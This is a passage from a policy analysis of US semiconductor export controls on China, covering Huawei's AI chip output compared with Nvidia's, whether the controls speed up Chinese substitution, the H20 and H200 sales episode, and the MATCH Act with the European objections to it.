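The largest American sites now have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in a year. In 2025, the builders of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, planned for roughly 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 1 million H100s at 2.5 H100s per chip. The biggest known Ascend clusters would be about an eighth to a twelfth of that size. DeepSeek's 160,000 950DTs would equal 81,000 H100s, and Huawei's 256,000-card cluster would equal 129,000.

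Huawei's Ascend chips still add up to enough computing power for serious training. At 30 percent of its rated speed, the DeepSeek cluster would take about eight months to perform 10²⁷ operations, ten times the 2023 US reporting threshold. But DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the cluster for running models, and nobody has shown that Ascend chips can sustain 30 percent in a training run of that size.

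Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, which seems hard to square with a 25-fold gap in chip output. Part of the explanation is that computing power grows exponentially, so even a large ratio is a fairly short time. Suppose the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year. A developer with a 25th of the leader's is then

log 25 / log 4 ≈ 2.3 years

behind. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and both sides have those methods, the delay falls to 1.3 years (log 25 / log 12). The growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that a gap of 25 times need not mean a gap of decades, or even of many years.

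That still leaves more than a few months, and Nvidia chips explain much of the rest. The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and its peers still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training and use domestic ones more for running the finished models. IDC's figures for 2025 put Nvidia at 2.2 million of the 4 million AI cards shipped in China, or 55 percent. These can't all be top-end chips, since they would be nearly half of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold worldwide that year, so the figure presumably includes many weaker cards. But Chinese companies can also keep using chips they bought in earlier years, and add rented and diverted ones.

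The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia therefore measures China's ability to replace imports, while the gap between Chinese and US models reflects all the resources Chinese labs can use. The small size of that gap is weak evidence that Huawei has made the controls pointless, because Huawei's chips trained few of the models in question. It is better evidence that a lead in chips doesn't produce an equal lead in models, because labs that are behind can learn from published research and existing models, and can concentrate scarce chips on one training run.

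A comparison of the best models misses some effects of a chip shortage. Companies often need more computing power to serve customers and try out ideas than for the final training run. Huawei's 60 percent price increase suggests that Chinese buyers want far more chips than they can get. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed its next model.

The imported chips won't hide Huawei's limits forever. Beijing has steered buyers toward domestic chips even after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China (2026)*. Xu now says Ascends outsell Nvidia's chips there, according to *ServerNews' Глава Huawei (2026)*, though he admits Nvidia's share is hard to measure. If he is right, the stock of Nvidia chips in China will age while American labs install Rubins. Chinese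 labs would then have to train more of their models on Ascends, and the gap between Chinese and American models would be a much better measure of how far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's.

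## Whether controls speed up the building of a Chinese supply chain

Export controls may weaken the chokepoints they rely on. If they lead China to build substitutes sooner than it otherwise would have, each year of controls reduces a government's power to restrict supply later. This is plausible, because Huawei, SMIC and CXMT have all grown under restrictions. But China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to that growth.

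### The argument and who makes it

The argument has five steps:

1. A foreign government blocks a sale, and a Chinese buyer who preferred the foreign product has to buy at home.
2. Domestic suppliers gain customers they couldn't have won on quality. The Chinese government adds money because it no longer trusts foreign supply.
3. Engineers find the faults in the domestic products by running them on real production lines, and the products improve.
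4. The foreign supplier loses its Chinese revenue and has less to spend on research.
5. The domestic product becomes good enough that Chinese buyers would not switch back. From then on, the threat of refusal has no force.

Under its co-founder Jensen Huang, Nvidia argued for years that export controls speed up the building of a Chinese supply chain. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure, saying they had spurred Chinese companies on and won them government support. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports that he resigned as chief executive in November 2026.

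Several think tanks agree, at least in part, that export controls speed up the building of a Chinese supply chain. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the controls as "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for Chinese chip autonomy. CEPA, another Washington think tank, calls the effect "boomeranging". *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang's conclusion that "American restrictions have accelerated China's innovation drive". It also cites a similar warning in a 1996 US National Academies report on cryptography, that controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition".

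Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in 2024 that "export controls are working" and that Chinese technology was years behind. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* calls it "simply wrong" to say that controls always speed up Chinese self-reliance or that selling more to China always slows it.

Chinese commentators make somewhat conflicting claims about whether controls speed up domestic substitution. *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) cites experts who say that tighter restrictions could prompt more homegrown innovation. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing research institute, told Ma that domestic substitution is unstoppable whether Washington tightens or eases its controls. If Xiang is right, the controls aren't driving substitution, and Washington loses little by using them.

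Most of these speakers had something to gain. Nvidia wanted to sell chips, Chinese state media want the controls lifted, and Raimondo was defending her own policy.

### What economic theory adds

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this argument formally. A powerful country, the hegemon, sells inputs that other countries depend on. It can threaten to withhold them unless foreign firms do something against their interests, such as paying more or accepting a political demand. A firm gives in only if complying would hurt it less than losing the inputs. The hegemon's power over a firm is therefore how much better the firm does with the inputs than without them.

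A target government can narrow that gap by subsidizing a domestic alternative or restricting the use of the foreign product. In the model, governments choose these policies before the hegemon makes its threats, so expecting to be refused the product is enough to make a country look for a substitute.

In April 2018, Washington banned sales of US-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, although CSIS points out that no significant US control applied to YMTC at the time. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time.

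The simplest version of the model concerns financial services. In it, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon, and all of them are worse off than they would be without coercion. The hegemon can do better by committing in advance to limit its threats. Other countries then have less reason to build alternatives, and the hegemon keeps more of its power.

Washington would struggle to make such a promise credible. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, says of Washington's controls, "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses."

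Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises disproportionately as the hegemon nears full control of an input, so a supplier with 95 percent of a market has much more of it than one with 85 percent. A standard formula for the kind of production function they use makes this concrete. If a buyer loses suppliers that had a share s of its spending on an input, the cost of that input rises by a factor of

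(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. With σ = 5, chosen only for illustration, the loss of a 95 percent supplier raises the cost by 111 percent. For an 85 percent supplier the increase is 61 percent, and for a 75 percent supplier it is 41 percent. The first ten points of market share that the target wins back therefore remove about two and a half times as much leverage as the next ten. For a country like China, a little diversification early on is worth a lot.

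The formula assumes that the domestic product does the same job, only less well or at a higher price. This is roughly true of many etching tools but not of leading-edge lithography, because Chinese machines for older chips can't print the layers that need EUV, however many are used.

The theory also concerns coercion, in which the hegemon hopes never to have to carry out its threat, whereas the chip controls are mostly a policy of denial. A government that only wants to keep chips from China, and never planned to trade access for concessions, loses less when its bargaining power declines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model closer to this case, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very lenient ones let it keep getting around them.

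### A simple model of when to use a control

The trade-off can be written as a single inequality. What follows is an illustration, not an estimate.

Suppose that a control used now denies China an input for Tc years, until China replaces it. Without the control, China would have gone on buying the input and would have replaced it only after Tn years. By holding back, the supplier's government keeps the power to refuse during the years between Tc and Tn. Using the control now pays if

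D × Tc > L × (Tn − Tc)

where D is the value of one year of denial and L is the value of one year of later leverage.

With Tc = 10 and Tn = 15, the condition becomes

D × 10 > L × 5, or D > 0.5 × L.

The control leads China to develop a substitute five years sooner, but it still makes sense as long as denying China the chips for a year is worth more than half a year of leverage later.

The same acceleration matters much more for an input that China can replace quickly. The HBM control began at the end of 2024, and CXMT may make up much of the shortfall in 2028, so Tc is about four years. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and may not replace them until about 2037, so Tc for them is about 18 years. The table's five-year acceleration is invented.

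| Input | Tc | Tn | The control pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 | 15 | D > 0.5 × L |
| HBM, roughly | 4 | 9 | D > 1.25 × L |
| EUV, roughly | 18 | 23 | D > 0.28 × L |

Erosion is therefore a stronger objection to controls on weak chokepoints than to controls on strong ones.

The formula leaves out leverage during the first Tc years, on the assumption that offering to lift a control is as useful in a negotiation as threatening to impose one. If using the control destroyed that bargaining power, 15 years of leverage would be lost in the first example, and D would have to exceed 1.5 × L.

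Leaks also make a control harder to justify. If stockpiles and smuggling replace 40 percent of what the control withholds, a year of denial is worth only 60 percent as much, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.5 to 0.83. China still has a strong reason to build its substitute, so a leaky control can cause the full erosion while denying China only part of the supply. The US government came close to this outcome when it let Chinese buyers stock up on HBM before the deadline.

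Much of the disagreement over the controls is about D and L. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive put a high value on denial now, while those who expect a rivalry lasting decades give more weight to later leverage. Discounting the future at 5 percent a year lowers the threshold in the first example from 0.5 to about 0.34.

Tc could also be longer than Tn, because a control can delay the substitute by cutting Chinese firms off from foreign parts and advice they need to build their own products. In that case, the right side of the inequality is negative, and the control is worthwhile even if denial is worth very little. Whether a control speeds up or delays the substitute is an empirical question, but nobody can observe how China's supply chain would have developed without controls.

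### Domestic tools in Chinese factories

Chip factories' equipment purchases are the clearest evidence of substitution. Chinese-made tools made up 35 percent of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The share was about 10 percent three years earlier, and the government had aimed for 30 percent.

Progress varies widely by type of tool. Domestic suppliers' share has passed 40 percent in both etching and thin-film deposition. Their share is 25 percent in metrology (measuring and inspecting wafers) and 18 percent in lithography, where most of the machines are for older chips and packaging.

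Since the end of 2025, China has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. This guarantees Chinese toolmakers the customers that, according to the erosion argument, they need. Chinese chipmakers have good commercial reasons to resist such a rule while better foreign tools are available, but fewer once they fear that Washington might cut off parts and service for those tools. The controls therefore probably made the rule easier to impose.

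Naura, whose products include etching and deposition tools, has benefited most visibly. Its revenue was 27.14 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. If the fourth quarter matched that pace, its annual revenue grew about sixfold in five years, or 43 percent a year. It is now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment, ahead of KLA of the United States, and has orders extending into 2027. AMEC, another large Chinese toolmaker, increased its revenue by more than 30 percent in 2025. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with links to Huawei, showed around 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025.

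The 35 percent figure may be somewhat high. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and less in 2025. If it spent $45 billion in 2025, a 35 percent share would mean that domestic suppliers sold almost $16 billion worth of tools. Naura sold at most about $5 billion of that, so AMEC, SiCarrier and many smaller firms would have had to sell nearly $11 billion. The association may therefore count purchases by something other than value. CSIS put the domestic share by value at 9.6 percent in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 percent.

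Stockpiling also distorts the trend. Suppose factories buy $40 billion of foreign tools and $10 billion of domestic ones in one year. The next year they still have foreign tools in storage, so they buy only $25 billion more, while their domestic purchases stay at $10 billion. The domestic share rises from 20 to 29 percent even though Chinese toolmakers sold no more than before. Something like this probably happened in 2025, when China's purchases fell after two years of heavy buying, though it can't explain Naura's growth.

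In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the software company Empyrean jointly described China's chip tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and wanted the government to consolidate it.

Still, the figures show that controls are losing force in etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers have advanced most. American companies and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in these tools. Applied Materials, one of the American leaders, expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue this fiscal year. Controls on the tools that turn ordinary memory lines into HBM lines would fall into this category, so they will lose force sooner than controls on lithography, where the Netherlands has the longest-lasting leverage.

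### A policy older than the controls

China called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in a 2006 plan, set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, all well before the ZTE ban. A technical roadmap from September 2015 set the following targets, according to CSIS.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tools for 90–32 nm chips made in China | 2020 | About 10–15% of all tools in 2023 |
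| Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China | 2020 | Very few sales by SMEE |
| 30% of the tools for 20–14 nm chips made in China | 2025 | 35% of all tools in 2025 |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | 2025 | First machines in factory tests in 2026 |
| Chinese EUV machines | 2030 | A prototype that has made no working chips |

The Chinese government clearly wanted a domestic chipmaking tool industry regardless of export controls, and it was funding one before the most important controls, those of October 2022. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

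*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds a similarly long trend in science. The study links Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them and sorts those papers by country. China's share of those papers rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025, overtaking the American share in 2021. The study concludes that restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge are losing their effect. This is weak evidence about restrictions on machines, because Chinese engineers can read the research on EUV but still can't buy Zeiss mirrors.

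The timing of the tool purchases partly supports the erosion argument. The domestic share was only about 10 percent in 2022, after seven years of targets and subsidies, but it reached 35 percent three years later. Chinese chipmakers had mostly ignored the government's wishes as long as they could buy better tools abroad. But research subsidies take years to produce a tool that a factory will accept, so part of the increase would have happened without the controls.

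Spending on research points the other way. CSIS collected the accounts of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that their research budgets grew extremely fast both before and after the controls, with somewhat slower growth after 2021. CSIS suggests one explanation, though it doesn't consider it proven. The restrictions of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese companies want domestic tools but didn't stop them from getting foreign help to build them. The controls of 2022 and 2023 could hardly increase that desire any further, but they did cut off American parts and experts. (CSIS's data exclude Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may have expanded the most.)

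If that explanation is right, a control that a government threatens but doesn't impose is the worst kind, because it gives Chinese companies a reason to find substitutes and leaves them the means to do so. The explanation also implies that Washington had already suffered much of the harm from erosion by 2022, which in the simple model means Tn had already become shorter. Forgoing controls that October would not have restored the trust Chinese companies had in American suppliers before 2018.

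The controls may also have changed how Chinese firms work together. According to American Affairs, Huawei is now at the center of roughly 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain and about 30 organizations working on advanced lithography. Before the restrictions, Huawei bought its chips from TSMC and had little reason to build up Chinese toolmakers.

### What studies of companies have found

An older US export control is the closest thing to an experiment. In 2006 the US government drafted a rule restricting exports to China of 77 categories of products with both civilian and military uses. It dropped 18 of them after a review, and the rule took effect for the other 59 in 2007. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after 2007.

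Importers of the restricted products cut their purchases from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the earlier average. Their purchases of these products worldwide fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries replaced only part of the American supply. The same firms increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. The response was strongest among the Chinese companies that supplied these importers with the restricted products. Their patent applications in related technologies rose by 361 percent, while their applications in other fields did not increase significantly.

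This is good evidence for the second step of the erosion argument but weaker evidence for the later steps, because a patent application isn't a working product. The 361 percent increase probably started from a small number, since the suppliers became only 4.4 percentage points more likely to file any related patent. The comparison is also imperfect, because officials dropped those 18 categories partly because of how easily China could get the goods elsewhere.

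Studies of the Entity List, a US blacklist, give more mixed results. American companies need a license to sell to a firm on the list, and the government usually refuses. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, matched listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listed firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents after they were listed, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing these collaborators reduced the firms' innovation more than losing suppliers encouraged it.

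Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also used matched firms, with data from 2015 to 2022, and found that listing did not increase research spending. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency. They could not tell whether some listed firms had moved business into new, unlisted companies, so the true decline may be smaller.

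Albertson and colleagues also cite four studies that found more innovation, research or patenting after a listing. The choice of comparison firms may explain some of the disagreement. Washington lists companies because they are promising or strategically important, and such companies tend to grow faster than others even without controls. If researchers compare them with ordinary firms, they will attribute some of that growth to the listing.

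The evidence on suppliers is more consistent than the evidence on the listed companies. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields, even as patents fell in the fields that use it. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, found that targeted Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones. Controls can therefore hurt Huawei while helping suppliers like Naura, and the erosion argument depends mainly on those suppliers.

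None of these studies measures how many years sooner China will have a working substitute because of the controls. A 50 percent increase in research could bring an etching tool to market several years earlier but barely speed up the development of EUV mirrors.

In the short run, Chinese factories responded to the chip controls mostly by buying more foreign tools. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research center, uses monthly trade data on 32 product categories from 2017 to August 2024 to compare categories that US controls covered with those they didn't. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 percent, while equipment exports to China from other countries rose by an average of 66.2 percent, worth about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan.

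Those purchases probably took orders away from Chinese toolmakers for a while. When an ally still sells a good tool, buyers refused elsewhere turn to that ally first, so domestic suppliers gain most when all foreign suppliers refuse together. A control that meets the concentration condition more fully therefore denies China more, but it also gives Chinese firms a stronger reason to build their own product.

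### Whether lost sales cost foreign suppliers their lead

The fourth step of the argument, that lost revenue weakens the foreign supplier, has less support. Crosignani and colleagues found that when the US government restricted a Chinese company, its American suppliers lost an average of 2.5 percent of their stock-market value, or $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell, but their capital spending did not change significantly. The $130 billion measures shareholders' losses, not cuts to research.

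*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report from the think tank ITIF, estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Long argues that this would leave them with less money for research and that Washington should keep chip controls to a minimum. In the same model, South Korean firms gain $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, while firms in mainland China gain only $9 billion. Most of the lost American sales would therefore go to companies in allied countries. If those countries joined the restrictions, American firms would lose fewer sales to these rivals, but Chinese firms would probably gain more than $9 billion.

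CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports on a study that found no impact so far on innovation by the American firms affected by the recent controls.

The argument is also weaker during the AI boom. ASML and TSMC already have more orders than they can fill, so they lose little when they have to turn one customer away. This could change in a slump, when Chinese sales would matter much more to toolmakers' research budgets.

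### Selling chips to keep China dependent

If refusing to sell builds up Chinese suppliers, selling might hold them back. Nvidia promoted this policy, which would keep Chinese developers writing software for CUDA and leave Huawei with fewer customers. The United States tried it twice, with the H20 and the H200.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. The chip has only about 15 percent of an H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns and discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. The Chinese government again steered buyers toward domestic chips.

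The theory of Clayton and colleagues predicts this behavior, because in it a government that expects coercion restricts the foreign product as well as subsidizing a domestic one. A seller can offer chips to keep the buyer's country dependent, but that country's government can refuse them, even when its own companies want them.

Beijing allowed some purchases. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) to China in its fiscal third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If all of them were H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, that was 80,000 chips. Those sales would add more than a third to Huawei's output, which averages about 220,000 H100-equivalents per quarter this year.

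The sales also undercut the HBM control, because the United States forbids the sale of HBM stacks to China but was licensing the same memory inside finished chips. An H200 contains 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 80,000 of them would hold about 11 million gigabytes, half of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will get from Chinese HBM makers in all of 2026.

The sales probably didn't take any business away from Huawei, which can't meet the demand for its chips. As long as memory limits its production, Huawei will sell every Ascend it can make, whether or not Nvidia is in the market, so a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei few extra sales for now. The first step of the erosion argument applies much better to toolmakers, which had trouble finding customers, than to Huawei's AI chips.

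Nvidia's sales could still slow the adaptation of Chinese software to other chips, because developers have less reason to do that work while they can buy H200s. Chen Jing, a vice president of a Chinese technology research institute, told the Global Times that Nvidia's advantage from CUDA will weaken once customers can run their models reliably on other chips. In June 2026, Huawei and a unit of China Mobile tested an Ascend system on a live telecom network for tasks with long inputs, which suit the H200's fast memory.

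Selling to China can also strengthen the Chinese competitors that sales are supposed to hold back. CSIS gives solar cells and electric cars as examples. The United States did not control exports of equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys over 95 percent of its parts locally, and its suppliers now also sell to its Chinese rivals. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese chipmakers to use their machines and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for them. The solar and car examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers. But solar cells and cars are much easier to make than lithography machines, so the examples don't prove that controls would have worked in those industries or that they will work for chips.

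The H200 policy lasted less than a year. On November 17, 2026, five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. US approval remained in place (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), but Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-center revenue from China.

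Chen expects the H20s and H200s already in China to sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months, but expects the companies to have more difficulty once they need larger clusters to train their next models.

Keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips would require steady sales over many years, so that they could plan around those chips and see little point in replacing them. Instead, H20 sales were allowed, blocked and allowed again within about two years, and then the H200 became available and then unavailable. These interruptions gave Chinese companies another reason to prepare for the next one, and they make the episode a poor test of what reliable supply would have done.

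## Who decides over the suppliers, and how chips get around the controls

Washington could start and stop sales of the H20 and H200 on its own because Nvidia is an American company. Most of the other suppliers are foreign, so to restrict them Washington has to persuade their governments or extend US law to cover what they sell. In early December 2026, Congress was close to extending the law, over Dutch protests.

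No other government disputes American authority over Nvidia, but the company sells millions of chips a year, and some have reached China illegally.

### Six governments and the reach of US law

A company's home government normally decides what it may export. For the main suppliers to the AI chip industry, six governments matter.

| Government | Companies | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, Besi | Lithography machines, bonding tools |
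| Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf | Mirrors and lasers for ASML |
| Japan | Nikon, Canon, Tokyo Electron | Lithography machines, etching and deposition tools |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | High-bandwidth memory |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Leading-edge chips, advanced packaging |
| United States | Nvidia, Micron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | AI chips, memory, most other chipmaking tools |

The United States also claims authority over many goods that never enter the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad falls under US controls if it comes directly from American software or technology, or from a factory whose main equipment does. Nearly every advanced chip meets that description. The US government used the rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and to apply its December 2024 HBM control to two South Korean companies.

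A second rule applies US controls to a foreign product if controlled American content makes up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25 percent for goods going to China. Suppose a lithography machine costs €60 million and contains €9 million of controlled American parts. The share is 15 percent, so the rule would not cover the machine unless the threshold were lowered, for example to zero.

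In practice, these rules work because foreign companies need things from the United States. ASML gets light sources from its subsidiary Cymer in California, and Washington can forbid their use in machines bound for China. But American chipmakers depend on ASML just as heavily. If Washington cut ASML off from all American parts, Intel and Micron would soon be unable to get new lithography machines. The threat to withhold parts is therefore credible only if it is limited to machines for China.

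### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would use this leverage on the allies. Lawmakers introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the act's main targets.

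The original bill had two bans. One covered all of China and applied to "chokepoint" equipment that China can't make itself, including immersion DUV machines. Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* also lists a type of etching tool that works at very low temperatures, and says the ban covered tools for older chips too. The other ban applied to five companies: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, this second ban would have cut their factories off from all foreign equipment exports, servicing and technical support.

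Allied governments would have had 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the US Commerce Department would have had to extend American controls to their companies' products.

The bill has changed since then.

| | As introduced, April | House texts, April and June | As reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 | 150 days |
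| Servicing | Ban | License | US permission |
| Chinese factories singled out | All those of five named companies | Those making advanced chips, some companies listed in an earlier law, and all Chinese toolmakers | Final text not yet public |

The House texts are the most detailed public versions. The committee's version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers foreign products with any controlled American content, so US rules would apply to the machine in the example above. It also covers products that contain chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips, so the text would cover nearly all foreign chipmaking equipment.

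Its definition of chokepoint equipment resembles the third part of the concentration condition. A tool qualifies if no country of concern makes a version in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Officials would review the list every year, so a tool could in principle drop off once China had a real substitute. Annual review would suit etching and deposition tools, where Chinese suppliers are advancing quickly.

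The bill's coverage of Chinese toolmakers may matter as much as its rules for chip factories. Aishengna's immersion machines still depend on Japanese components, and under the House text, Washington would try to restrict those parts if Japan did not. The bill could then delay China's development of its own machines as well as its purchases of the foreign ones they would replace. When a control delays both, its erosion over time is not an argument against it.

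Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt as long as they remain foreign-owned. This would cover Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there, giving South Korea less reason to object. The Netherlands would get no comparable relief, because ASML's concern is its sales to Chinese-owned plants.

The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would expire after five years. If the final law has the same limit, it will lapse around the end of 2031. UBS expects China to be producing immersion machines in volume by then, while AI Futures Project expects that to happen several years later.

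The waiting period is a weakness because it could let China import a large part of what the law is meant to withhold. China imported about 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024, and at that rate would receive about 18 more in 150 days or 37 in 300. SMIC may need only a few dozen more scanners to meet China's 2027 targets. Chinese buyers would also have time to stock up on spare parts. The drafters saw this risk, and the House texts allow an extension only if officials report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. But stockpiling can happen quickly, as it did when Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the four weeks before the HBM control took effect.

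### A ride on the defense bill

Congress rarely passes export control bills on their own, so the sponsors attached this one to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills about finished chips. The House passed its own defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, according to MeriTalk, while the Senate's stalled. That summer, Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three chip bills.

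Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, seems to have removed the last obstacle in Congress on December 3, when he first signaled support for including the chip bills in the annual defense bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. As of December 5, both chambers still had to vote on the finished package, and the president had to sign it. To veto the chip bills, the president would have to reject the whole defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

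The two companion bills concern Nvidia more than ASML. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

All three bills would shift power from the administration to Congress, as well as between allies. The administration could license the H200 in December 2025 because the law left that decision to it. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the MATCH Act as an attempt to write export controls into law. A statute is harder to bargain away in trade talks than a regulation, so allies would have more reason to believe a control will last. They would also have less room to negotiate over it.

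Last year Nvidia, backed by the White House, successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defense bill.

### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government lobbied against the MATCH Act in June and stepped up its campaign once passage looked likely. On November 26, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). His first priority was to get the act removed from the defense bill. The next day, ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial parts.

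Foreign minister Tom Berendsen had made the same case in Beijing on November 25, saying that the Netherlands must decide on its own export controls. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that in early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise".

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to a Politico report relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. EU trade commissioner Maros Sefcovic said afterward that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Zeiss warned that the measures would fall disproportionately on European technology companies.

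(Xinhua and People's Daily are Chinese state media, with every reason to play up a quarrel between allies. The Dutch parliament's letter to Congress, though, shows that the opposition is real.)

Most of these statements are about who decides. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and requires export licenses for immersion machines, so it accepts some controls. Sefcovic offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". A negotiated Dutch rule might therefore achieve much of what the bill is meant to do, if the two sides could agree on which machines to cover.

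The Dutch also have money at stake. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. It has sold its EUV output through 2028, but it can't quickly move factory space and engineers from its DUV business to meet extra EUV demand. Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called the bill disastrous for ASML and the Dutch economy.

The bill's supporters had made their case before the autumn. *Statement*, from the advocacy group Vandenberg Coalition, objects that American toolmakers face restrictions in China while Dutch and Japanese competitors sell and service machines that contain American technology. According to Manufacturing Dive, Senator Andy Kim, a sponsor, said the bill "levels the competitive landscape" and that China must not gain the means to make advanced chips itself.

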